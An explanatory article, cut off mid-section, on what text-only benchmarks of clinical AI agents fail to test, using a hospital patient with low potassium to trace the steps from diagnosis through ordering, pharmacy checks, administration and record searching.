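# What text-only tests of clinical AI leave untested: orders, hospital record systems and physical care

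## From a written decision to care delivered

A clinical agent is an AI system that pursues a clinical task over several steps and can use tools, such as a search of the patient's record or the form doctors use to order drugs. Its reasoning core, usually a language model, takes in text and determines what the system does. The simplest way to test a clinical agent is a text-only evaluation, in which evaluators give the core alone a written case and grade its written answer, but nobody carries the answer out.

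A written test of clinical AI ends with the decision, but a patient's treatment depends on the steps that follow. When a doctor decides that a patient needs potassium, someone must enter an order that the hospital's software accepts, a pharmacist must release the drug, a nurse must give it to the patient, and someone must check later whether it worked. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the decision was right.

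### Agents, records and orders

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in medicine. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, selected systems by what they do rather than what their makers call them. It included only systems that pursue a goal through several steps and have at least one working mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback. It excluded language models that only answer questions.

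*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents in a simulated medical record system, uses pneumonia to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can recite the usual hospital treatment, while an agent could calculate a particular patient's risk scores, look up allergies, interacting drugs and earlier bacterial cultures, and then queue the antibiotics for a physician to sign.

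Agents also differ in how much they may do without a human. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from drafting text for a clinician's approval to placing orders directly. The pneumonia agent is somewhere in the middle, since a physician still signs.

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital software that stores patient data and that staff use to place orders and file notes. It contains laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses, drugs, procedures and a great deal of free text. Outside programs commonly reach it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface for reading and writing health records. The *FHIR Specification*, published by the standards organisation HL7, calls the format's basic building block a "resource". For example, a potassium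 result is an Observation resource, and a drug order is a MedicationRequest resource. Programs use different kinds of web request to read and create resources. Major vendors of hospital software, including Epic and Oracle Health, support the standard, according to *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of agents in an imitation record system.

An order is a structured instruction in the record system for a drug, test, referral or procedure. Most order-entry software can also handle hospital admissions, according to the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Orders differ from notes because other people act on them. For example, the pharmacy sends a drug up to the ward, or a technician comes to take blood. Action execution means turning a decision into an order or other operation that the hospital system accepts and carries out.

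### A patient with low potassium

Suppose a woman on a general ward has a potassium level of 3.2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) on her morning blood test. Anything below 3.5 counts as hypokalaemia, or low potassium. If untreated, it can disturb the heart's rhythm and, in severe cases, kill. Too much potassium can also kill, so hospitals have many rules for giving it, even though it is an ordinary treatment.

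Six steps lie between the patient's blood result and her recovery: (1) finding the facts, (2) deciding what to do, (3) writing the order, (4) getting the order through the hospital's checks, (5) delivering the physical care, and (6) monitoring the result.

To find the facts, somebody must first notice the woman's low potassium result. She will probably not report any symptoms. In *Optimising patient care*, a review for junior hospital doctors, Muthaluraj, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that about a fifth of hospital patients have hypokalaemia and note that most cases are found by chance on routine tests. The result can also be missed among the many other entries in a patient's record. The 100 Stanford patient records that Jiang and colleagues loaded into their test system contained 785,207 entries, an average of nearly 8,000 per patient.

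A doctor treating low potassium also needs other information from the record. The kidneys excrete about 90% of the potassium a person takes in, so the doctor needs to know how well they work before adding more. The doctor also needs the magnesium level, because more than half of patients with low potassium are also short of magnesium, and the kidneys may go on losing potassium until someone corrects that. The drug list may show the cause, since diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water), insulin, asthma inhalers such as salbutamol and some antibiotics all lower potassium. Muthaluraj and colleagues attribute 56% of hospital cases to treatment itself. The quick analyser that many wards use for blood gases can give a lower potassium reading than the laboratory does, so the record may show two levels for the same morning. The review advises revisiting the treatment once the laboratory value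 arrives.

Current British guidance, *Treating acute hypokalaemia in adults* from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, classes a potassium level of 3.0 to 3.5 mmol/L as mild hypokalaemia. It recommends 24 mmol of potassium by mouth up to two or three times a day, with lower doses for patients with impaired kidneys. Patients with mild hypokalaemia should get intravenous potassium only if they cannot take anything by mouth or through a feeding tube. The doctor should also look for the cause, which here may mean a hard choice about a diuretic the woman needs for her heart.

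*MedAgentBench* includes a version of this case as a task, with a simpler rule. The agent must order 10 milliequivalents (10 mmol) of oral potassium for every 0.1 that the level falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, the woman's level of 3.2 calls for 30 mmol. Under the SPS guidance, she could receive up to 72 mmol in a day, or less if her kidney function is poor. The *MedAgentBench* rule doesn't include kidney function. It makes the task easy to grade, but it should not be read as clinical advice.

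Real guidance allows more than one answer. For a potassium level of 2.8 mmol/L, SPS still starts with oral potassium, while Muthaluraj and colleagues introduce intravenous potassium below 3 mmol/L. Anyone grading a written answer about such a patient has to choose one approach or accept both.

Now the doctor has to write the order, with a drug, a dose, a route and a timing. "Replace potassium orally" is too vague, and even "24 mmol by mouth" is not quite complete, because pharmacies stock tablets in fixed strengths. The usual British effervescent tablet holds 12 mmol, so the dose is two tablets. In the country hospitals of Western Australia, the effervescent tablet holds 14 mmol, so no whole number of tablets makes 24 mmol. In *CAREAgent*, which describes an agent built to write orders, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) criticise existing agents for mostly stopping at the coarse decision and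 leaving out this kind of detail.

If the woman could not swallow, the order would need much more. WA Country Health Service's *Potassium Supplementation Procedure* (2025), the rulebook for those Australian hospitals, requires an intravenous order to state:

- the potassium salt, written in full;
- the amount in millimoles, never grams;
- the type and volume of the fluid that carries it;
- the rate in millilitres per hour;
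- the date and time to start, with the prescriber's signature and printed name.

An order for intravenous potassium must not include the words "stat" or "bolus", because a nurse who read them might give the drug fast, which can stop the heart. The order also goes on a different chart from the one for tablets. A doctor who knows potassium well could still get these details wrong in the first week at a new hospital.

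The hospital then checks the order. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety site, divides the path from prescriber to patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Electronic ordering mostly eliminates transcribing. At dispensing, the pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with other drugs, then releases the right quantity in the right form. Hospitals also restrict physical access to some drugs. They keep concentrated potassium in the pharmacy and a few critical-care areas, so a ward nurse cannot simply take it from the cupboard.

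These checks make an agent's mistakes harder to judge. A wrong dose that the pharmacist catches never reaches the patient, but PSNet still counts it as a medication error. A sound order can also be delayed for hours because the ward does not stock the product. Whether an order is sound depends partly on local rules. WA Country Health Service requires continuous heart monitoring when intravenous potassium runs faster than 10 mmol an hour, while SPS requires it above 20. An infusion at 15 mmol an hour without a monitor would break the first rule but not the second, though SPS also advises that the rate should not normally exceed 10.

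Once the tablets are on the ward, a nurse has to give them to the woman. *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) describes the traditional checklist of five "rights": right patient, drug, time, dose and route. In many hospitals the nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the software compares both with the order. When wristbands smudge or scanners fail, nurses find ways around the scan. The woman may also be vomiting, asleep or unwilling to drink something salty.

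Physical intervention means any act on the patient's body, from taking blood to surgery. To give an intravenous drug, someone has to place a tube in a vein, set the pump and keep checking the skin for leaks. The order on the screen doesn't show whether potassium has been mixed properly into the bag. WA Country Health Service tells staff who must mix the solution themselves to turn the bag fully over at least ten times, because unmixed potassium can reach the patient in one concentrated dose.

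Finally, someone has to monitor the patient's potassium. The Australian procedure calls for a new level at least daily until the patient is stable, while Muthaluraj and colleagues recommend one every two to four hours until then. Each check needs its own order and another blood draw. If the level has risen, the doctor can reduce the dose or stop. If it hasn't, the cause may be low magnesium, the diuretic, or vomited tablets, and the doctor has to gather facts again about a patient whose condition has changed since the morning.

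### What a text-only evaluation covers

Four forms of text-only evaluation are common. In an examination question, the model picks one of several listed answers, as in a medical licensing exam. In a written case, it reads a description of a patient and writes a diagnosis or plan, which graders compare with a reference answer or score using their own judgement. In a graded conversation, the model writes the next reply in a chat, and graders mark it against a list of criteria. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's HealthBench as 5,000 such conversations with criteria written by physicians. In a simulated consultation, the model plays the doctor and questions a patient played by an actor or a second language model, who answers from a prepared case history.

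The potassium case shows how much of the work each form takes in.

| Step | Does a text-only evaluation cover it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the facts | Mostly no. The author of the case has already chosen the relevant facts. In a simulated consultation the model must ask for some of them. |
| 2. Decide | Yes. This is what the graders mark. |
| 3. Write the order | No. The answer may name a drug and a dose, but no record system has to accept it. |
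| 4. Pass through the hospital's checks | No. |
| 5. Act on the body | No. |
| 6. Watch the result | No. At most, the text of the case supplies a later result. |

The entry for step 1 needs qualifying, because a written case about the woman would probably give her potassium, kidney function and diuretic within a few lines. By including them, the case's author tells the model that they matter. A simulated consultation removes some of that help, but it still replaces searching a record with a conversation. In *AgentClinic* (2024), a test of this form, the model requests a scan by typing a command, and nobody has to take the patient to the scanner.

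The names of tests are a poor guide to which steps they include. Fan and colleagues sort medical agent studies into five levels, from "static benchmark", which includes examination questions, to trials in working hospitals. The second level, "agent benchmark", can include both a simulated consultation conducted entirely in chat and a test in which the agent must place an order in a sandbox (a copy or imitation of a record system, where its actions cannot affect patients). That label alone doesn't show whether the agent had to write an order.

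Success at step 2 is some evidence about the other five steps, because an agent that picks the wrong treatment will order the wrong treatment, however smoothly the hospital then delivers it. But Patil and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which does well in isolation will also do well inside a clinical workflow. Writing an order is a software task that engineers can test and repair, while giving an infusion is physical work at the bedside. A good decision could therefore be strong evidence about one of these steps and almost none about the other.

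## What a text-only score measures and what follows from it

For several years, the standard written test of medical AI was MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. *AgentClinic* reports that the best score on US licensing questions rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, against a human pass mark of 60%. By the time of *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), models were getting about 99% on MedQA. With scores this high, the test can't distinguish good models from better ones, so developers and hospitals have moved to other tests.

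### Graded replies: HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test something closer to what people ask a chatbot. Each conversation has its own criteria, such as including a necessary fact or avoiding jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The test has 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries helped to build it (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Many of the conversations run to several turns, but the model writes only the last one, so it may earn points for asking a good question but never receives an answer.

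Each criterion carries points, which are negative when it describes something a reply should avoid. A second language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. Suppose a rubric for the woman with low potassium gave 8 points for a suitable oral dose, 7 for asking about her kidneys and 5 for suggesting a magnesium test, and took off 6 for recommending a drip. A reply that covered the dose and the magnesium but didn't ask about her kidneys would get 13 out of 20, or 65%. That doesn't mean 65% of such patients would get the right treatment, and if the woman's kidneys are failing, the question the reply left out is the most important one.

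HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI added in 2026, applies the same method to clinicians' own questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists its tasks as consulting on a patient's care, writing documents and doing medical research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI adjusts these scores for reply length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

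Models now beat doctors on tests of this kind. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit, and GPT-5.4 in the company's product for clinicians outscored them. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for context it needed. According to the news site The Decoder, doctors could improve the replies of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newer models were outscoring physicians without any help. Writing long chat replies is an unusual task for a doctor, though, so these results are weaker evidence of how models and doctors would compare on a ward.

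A high score on HealthBench Professional is evidence that a model writes replies physicians approve of when it is given the relevant facts in a chat. For some uses, that is nearly all a buyer needs to know. ChatGPT for Clinicians had no connection to hospital record systems when it launched, so a clinician had to supply the facts and act on the replies. The score is fairly direct evidence about such a product, but much weaker evidence about an agent that gathers the facts and carries out the actions itself.

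### A wider range of written work: MedHELM

MedHELM, an academic test suite, covers a much wider range of written work. Its developers listed 121 tasks, from planning treatment to assigning billing codes, and matched them to 37 tests. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed the list. Twelve of the 13 tests that the team created from scratch use health records, whereas only about 5% of evaluations of language models in health care use real record data. The team also keeps 14 datasets private, partly so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

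MedHELM counts exact matches when a question has a fixed answer. For free text, a jury of three language models rates each answer's accuracy, completeness and clarity. The team compared the jury's ratings with those of practising clinicians on 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury scored 0.47 with the clinicians, and the clinicians scored 0.43 with one another. The automatic grader is therefore about as good as a human one, but both scores are low. Clinicians often disagree about the quality of medical writing, and a better grader would not change that.

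The nine models in the published comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pattern across tasks is more interesting than their absolute scores, which are out of date. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 for writing clinical notes and between 0.76 and 0.89 for communicating with patients, but between 0.53 and 0.63 for administration and workflow. The models had particular trouble with calculating medical values from notes, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. In these tasks, as in writing an order, a nearly right answer is still wrong, though the model still answers only in text.

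### A simulated consultation: AMIE

The most demanding text-only study so far is Google's test of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system built on its Gemini models. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on the same 100 invented cases, with three visits per case. Patient actors typed their answers in a chat window without knowing whether they were talking to a doctor or AMIE. After each visit AMIE or the doctor wrote a plan, and three specialists rated it. At the next visit the actor reported how the symptoms had changed and what the tests had found.

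The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, against 72% for the doctors, then 96% against 80% at the second visit and 98% against 81% at the third. The widest gap was in precision. At the first visit, the specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of cases and the doctors' in 62%. An earlier version of AMIE might have written "prescribe an antibiotic", while this one could name the drug, dose, route and duration. Some of the gap may reflect how much a doctor is willing to type into a study questionnaire. The doctors also practised in Canada and India, while the cases followed British guidelines, though the doctors could consult these for as long as they liked.

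This is good evidence that AMIE can question a cooperative patient by text and plan care over several visits about as well as a primary care doctor. Liévin and colleagues are cautious about claiming more. Their cases had definite answers and involved little searching through old records, and AMIE typed its orders as free text that no pharmacist checked. They conclude that AMIE "is not ready for real-world translation", although a small study has already tried its history-taking on real urgent-care patients under live supervision.

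Liévin and colleagues expect real order-entry software to help AMIE. Such software often fills in standard doses and offers only the drugs on an approved list, and alerts and pharmacists catch some of the remaining errors. If they are right, free text is the harder test. Their study couldn't settle this, because AMIE never used an ordering system. (MIRA, a system described in *Nature* the same week, did choose its orders from a menu, of more than 85,000 options.)

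The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* prints a sample plan for Gurmeet, an invented patient with an undiagnosed hormone-producing tumour of the adrenal gland. AMIE's plan calls for blood pressure measurements in both arms, a heart tracing, several blood tests and a 24-hour urine collection. These requests are sensible, but nearly all require somebody to do something to or with Gurmeet. In the study, the script for the next visit supplied test results, so it didn't matter whether anyone could have collected the urine properly. The plan also recommends a short course of a painkiller such as paracetamol without giving a dose, which would make it inadequate as an order. The supplement also faults the plan's reasoning for leaving out genetic testing and not explicitly considering whether Gurmeet's blood pressure is already an emergency.

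### From a score to a permission

Medical schools have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because they also use test results to decide who may treat patients. George Miller, an American medical educator, proposed the usual framework, a pyramid with four levels, in *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990). From the bottom up, a student "knows" the facts, "knows how" to apply them to a case on paper, "shows how" by performing under observation in a staged setting, and "does" the work in everyday practice.

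MedQA tests the bottom two levels, and HealthBench mostly tests "knows how". The AMIE study reaches "shows how" because its format comes from the staged consultations with actors that medical schools use to test students at that level. But AMIE only demonstrated that it could hold a consultation by text and write a plan. It has reached only "knows how" for ordering potassium, and it has at most described how to put a tube in a vein. A single system can therefore be on different levels for different steps of the same patient's care. Tests such as *PhysicianBench*, in which an agent works inside an imitation record system, test ordering at the "shows how" level.

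The pyramid describes people, which matters when a company compares its model's exam score with a doctor's. A new doctor who passes a licensing exam has also spent years on wards, has used the ordering software under supervision, and can physically examine and treat patients. The licensing board can assume all this when it interprets a doctor's score, but for an AI system it would have only the score. *AgentClinic* cites research finding that even for young doctors, the US licensing exam is a poor predictor of later performance.

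Specialists in educational testing would say that validity belongs to the argument that leads from a score to a particular use of it, not to the test itself. Michael Kane, who developed this view in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), divides the argument into four inferences, each of which can fail separately: from the performance to a score, from the score to how the candidate would do on similar test items, from there to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision.

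AMIE scored 95% for appropriate plans at the first visit. The score is a fairly secure measure of the plans themselves, because three specialists rated every plan, although the low agreement among clinicians in MedHELM is a reason not to read much into small differences. Generalising to similar cases is reasonable within limits. With 100 cases, chance alone leaves the true rate somewhere between about 89% and 98%, and Liévin and colleagues say that their mix of cases doesn't represent an ordinary practice. The study doesn't show how AMIE would perform outside the test, because it left out record searches, order entry and physical care. Whether 95% is high enough depends on what the system would be allowed to do. It might be plenty for drafting a plan that a doctor reads before acting, but far too low for ordering intravenous potassium unsupervised.

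### How success rates combine

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the steps nobody has measured. It covers the first five steps in the potassium case: finding the facts, deciding, writing the order, getting it through the hospital's checks and giving the tablets. It assumes for now that care succeeds only if all five steps do.

| What is known | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
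| Each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded | About 77% |
| Each step succeeds in 95% of all cases, and nobody knows how the failures overlap | Between 75% and 95% |
| The decision is right in 95% of cases, and nobody has measured the other steps | Between 0% and 95% |

The first row comes from multiplying the success rates of the five steps, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774. For the whole sequence to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

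In the second row, each of the five steps fails for 5 out of 100 patients. If all the failures fall on the same five patients, the other 95 get the right care. If each step fails for a different five, only 75 do. Without knowing how the failures overlap, we can say only that the number is between 75 and 95. In general, the chance that every step works is at most the success rate of the weakest step, and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 100%).

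Liévin and colleagues report AMIE's results for each visit separately, but a patient would want a good plan at all three. AMIE's failure rates of 5%, 4% and 2% add up to 11%, so it produced three appropriate plans in between 89% and 95% of cases. The doctors' failure rates were 28%, 20% and 19%, so their possible range is far wider, from 33% to 72%. High success rates keep the combined rate within a narrow range, but only if all of them have been measured.

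A text-only evaluation measures how often an agent makes the right decision, but not how often it carries that decision out. An agent that always chooses the right dose but can't submit an order succeeds with no patients, yet it would get the same written score as one that also submits every order correctly. Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents still concentrate on measures such as accuracy and report less consistently on whether the agent carried out its steps reliably or recovered from errors. The rates that a text-only score leaves out are therefore often unavailable.

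Even the 95% at the top of that range holds only if the agent decides as well with facts it has found itself as with facts the test supplied. Suppose it finds everything it needs for 80% of patients and decides correctly for 95% of them, but for only half of the other 20%. It then decides correctly for 86% of all patients (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), although its reasoning hasn't changed. The rate could also go up if the record contains a useful fact that the author of a written case would have left out.

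The model underestimates how often care succeeds because it treats every failure as final. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose, or a nurse may call the doctor about an odd order, and care can then succeed despite the agent's failure. The numbers therefore describe what the agent achieves before anyone corrects it, which is what matters when deciding how much correction it needs.

HealthBench scores shouldn't go into this calculation. A score of 63.4% is the share of rubric points earned, and nobody knows what proportion of the scored replies would have led to the right treatment.

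### Two cases in which the written score did not carry over

*AgentClinic* turned exam questions from MedQA into consultations. One language model played the patient and was given the symptoms and history, while another was given the examination findings and test results. The model under test played the doctor and had 20 turns to ask questions and request tests before giving a diagnosis. A fourth model compared that diagnosis with the correct one.

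Accuracy dropped sharply in the *AgentClinic* consultations, although they required the same medical knowledge as MedQA, the written licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on the exam, according to *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), but diagnosed 51.6% of patients correctly in *AgentClinic*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1%, and Llama 2 scored 4.5%. Some models fell to less than a tenth of their exam accuracy. The ranking also changed, and a model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its accuracy in the consultations.

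Part of the reason is that the models didn't collect all the facts. In a sample of conversations that the developers reviewed, GPT-4 obtained 67% of the relevant information on average, with 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. That difference isn't large, so missing facts probably don't explain the whole drop. The consultation also removes the list of possible answers, and the limit on turns matters. GPT-4's accuracy halved to 25% with 10 turns instead of 20, and fell to 43% with 30, perhaps because the conversation had become too long for the model to handle well. Three human physicians who tried the same task averaged 54%, with very wide variation, which suggests that the format itself is awkward.

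Liu and colleagues ran newer models through the same cases, and GPT-4.1 diagnosed only 1.4% of the patients correctly. According to The Decoder, the same model outscored physicians on HealthBench and also served as that test's grader. On a version of *AgentClinic* with medical images, it gave no diagnosis within the limit in at least 93% of cases. The same failure, rather than a lack of medical knowledge, very likely explains much of its low score here. A better prompt might fix this fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted it from the HealthBench score. A hospital that bought an agent because of that score would have discovered the problem only after installing it.

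These models are all old now, and current ones may not lose as much. AMIE also had to gather its facts through conversation, and it did as well as doctors. *AgentClinic* is stronger evidence that written scores can fail to transfer than of how large the loss is today.

In the other experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants were asked what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use.

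When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without an assigned model. Much of what the models could identify on their own didn't reach the users. Users left out important symptoms, and the models gave them both good and bad suggestions, among which they didn't always choose correctly. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain bleed, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

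Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human users with language models playing patients, as *AgentClinic* does. The simulated users did better than the real ones and didn't predict where the real ones would fail. This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on simulated patients, and one reason to give a little more weight to AMIE's results, which came from trained human actors. But actors know their script and have agreed to cooperate, so they may be easier to interview than a frightened patient at home.

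The study is limited as evidence about clinical agents. The participants were not doctors or nurses, they weren't actually ill, and the models were already dated when the final paper appeared. Clinicians would presumably supply better information and notice more of the bad suggestions. But the general pattern still applies to clinical agents. A model scored about 95% on a written task while another step in the process was weak, and the written score did not reveal that weakness.

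### The case for written tests

Developers still have good reasons to rely on written tests, which put no patient at risk and are cheap and easy to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* is an open implementation of OpenAI's test, so other researchers can rerun it on a new model. The AMIE study, by comparison, needed 21 doctors, a cast of actors, and three specialist ratings for each of 600 consultations. By the time it appeared in *Nature*, AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was several generations old. Using a multiple-choice test, Liévin and colleagues found that newer general-purpose models could match AMIE on questions about medicines without the specially built system around them.

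Written tests are also good at ruling systems out. MedHELM tested three small open models on calculating medical values from patients' notes, and they scored between 1% and 9%. Those scores are enough to conclude, without a simulated ward, that these models shouldn't calculate doses by themselves. The GPT-4.1 result shows that a very low score can come from a test's format, so it makes sense to look at the wrong answers before rejecting a model. But if a system has all the facts and still chooses the wrong drug, better software for placing orders won't correct that choice.

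The same arithmetic that reveals the gaps in a text-only score also shows when improving reasoning should come first. If an agent decides correctly 60% of the time and places the right order in 95% of those cases, its overall success rate is 57%. Perfecting its orders would raise that rate to 60%, while raising its correct decisions to 95% would bring it to about 90%. The written test measures this agent's main weakness, and engineers would gain less by working on the ordering software.

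It is less clear how low a written score must be to disqualify a system. Liévin and colleagues also tested AMIE and primary care doctors on RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder questions, with access to drug information, AMIE scored 57.9% and the doctors 47.8%. Doctors who would fail this test prescribe drugs every day, mostly safely. The questions are harder than ordinary practice, partly because the developers chose ones that Gemini couldn't answer without looking the drug up. Doctors at work can also ask a pharmacist. A written test can underestimate a clinician who works in a functioning hospital, as well as overestimate an agent that has never had to work in one.

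## Finding the facts in the patient's record

A written case gives the model the relevant facts about the woman with low potassium, but in a hospital a clinical agent has to find them itself. For *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) built a test from the real, anonymised records of a Boston hospital, where patients have about 9,000 entries each on average. In FHIR format, one patient's record comes to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), more than any model they considered could take in at once. The agent therefore has to search the record and choose its search terms before it knows what the record contains.

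### One query, step by step

Suppose it is nine in the morning and the agent needs the woman's latest potassium level from the past 24 hours. Assume that it already has the right patient, which is a separate problem. Among the thousands of entries in her record are these five (the values are invented):

| Sample taken | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, 06:10 | Potassium, laboratory | 3.6 mmol/L |
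| Today, 06:05 | Potassium, laboratory | 3.2 mmol/L |
| Today, 06:30 | Potassium, urine | 28 mmol/L |
| Today, 07:40 | Potassium, blood gas analyser | 2.9 mmol/L |
| Today, 08:30 | Potassium, laboratory | No result, sample damaged |

A FHIR query for the level could look like this:

`Observation?patient=1234&code=K&date=ge2026-03-10T09:00&_sort=-date`

It requests observations for patient 1234 with the code K (potassium, in some systems) from 9 a.m. yesterday onward, newest first. Each part of the request can contain an error.

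The agent first has to choose the right type of entry. One question in *FHIR-AgentBench* was how many times since 3 December a patient had an entry for ostomy output, waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening in the abdomen. The agent retrieved 98 Procedure entries, found no match and answered 0. The hospital stores these measurements as Observations, and the right answer was 68.

Then it needs the right code. Another agent looked for a patient's respiratory rate under its code in LOINC, an international coding system for tests and measurements. The hospital used its own code, so the agent reported that nobody had measured the rate that day, although the record showed 21 breaths a minute at 2 a.m. In the woman's case, searching for the laboratory's code might miss the blood gas reading, and searching for "potassium" would also bring up the urine test.

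Dates and sorting also matter. Yesterday's 3.6 is nearly 27 hours old, so the query has to exclude it. *ART* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examined the mistakes of earlier agents and found that some had picked an old value because they never sorted the results, while others had reported "no recent potassium level found" when the record contained one.

Even after a perfect query, the agent has to decide which potassium result to use. The newest entry has no value, so the latest reading is the 2.9 from the blood gas analyser. But these analysers can read low, and the laboratory's 3.2 is less than two hours older. The choice affects treatment, because Muthaluraj and colleagues start intravenous potassium below 3.0. A careful doctor would probably send another sample, since the last one failed. A written case would have included only one number, so the model would not have had to choose.

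The woman's drug list is also hard to search, because a FHIR drug order often contains only a link to a separate entry with the drug's name. When Lee, Bach and colleagues had an agent count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine, it retrieved 77 orders, looked for the name in the orders themselves and answered 0 instead of 1. An agent that made this mistake with the woman's record could miss the diuretic that is causing her low potassium.

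### How often agents get the answer right

*FHIR-AgentBench* has 2,931 questions about single patients, adapted from questions that hospital staff wanted to ask of their records. Most need two record entries or fewer, but one needs 2,257. For about 24% of the questions, the record contains no matching entry, and the agent has to recognise this. Lee, Bach and colleagues kept these questions because real searches often find nothing.

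The best agent, which could search several times and write short programs to process what it retrieved, answered 50% of the questions correctly. Without the programs, the same model answered only 20% correctly, although it retrieved slightly more of the necessary entries (71% against 68%). Much of the difficulty therefore came after the search, in following links and filtering the results. Even when an agent had retrieved everything it needed, it answered less accurately if it had also retrieved a lot of irrelevant entries.

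These scores are out of date, because the best agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and the other three models were about as old. The researchers also limited every model to 32,000 tokens at a time, about a hundredth of an average record. The mistakes are more useful than the 50% figure, because hospitals still use local codes and linked entries.

*ART* also used old models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 200 tasks of each of three types. At first, GPT-4o-mini retrieved the right value in 42.5% of the retrieval tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 54.5%. Both reached 100% after the researchers added one line to the prompt telling them to sort by date, so the low first scores didn't mean that the models were unable to search a record.

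The other two types of task proved harder. For averages over 24 hours, such as a patient's mean glucose, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 28% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64%. When the agent had to compare a result with a threshold and order treatment if necessary, the scores were 32% and 38%. These threshold scores may be unreliable. Mantravadi and colleagues illustrate the mistakes that motivated these tasks with potassium cases in which agents judged levels of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL not to be low. Those levels are normal for magnesium, which laboratories measure in mg/dL, so the answer key may have marked correct answers as wrong.

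Newer agents do much better at answering specific questions. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 51 questions that required database searches and calculations, first in five batches and then all together. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly in both formats. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered 48 correctly in batches but only 27 when it received them together, because it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answer from the examples it had been given. Opus 5.5 avoided this by dividing the work among four copies of itself.

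This is strong evidence that the best agents can now retrieve a clearly specified fact, although it comes from one attempt at a small set of questions. The agents also had worked examples of the calculations, and a hospital would have to write its own.

Opus 5.5 did less well when nobody told it what to look for. In eight further tasks, the researchers planted errors, such as physically impossible measurements and contradictory personal details, in a database of more than 800,000 rows. An agent had to find all the required errors to pass. Opus 5.5 passed four of the eight tasks, the best result of the six agents. Finding the woman's low potassium in the first place is more like these tasks than like answering a question about her potassium.

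### Vague questions and repeated runs

Clinicians ask questions in everyday language, which an agent must turn into database queries. They ask for "recent labs", or use a drug's brand name when the record has only the generic one. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a test of how well agents handle such questions. In each of its 366 tasks, a language model plays a user who starts with a vague question and gives details when the agent asks for them.

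The test uses two hospital databases that store the same kinds of facts differently. One keeps a prescription as a single piece of text, "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while the other has separate columns for drug, dose and unit. Both databases are public and models had often memorised their layout, so the researchers renamed every table and column. The agents then had to explore the databases, as they would at an unfamiliar hospital.

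Each agent attempted every task five times. The table shows the results for o4-mini, which had the highest average.

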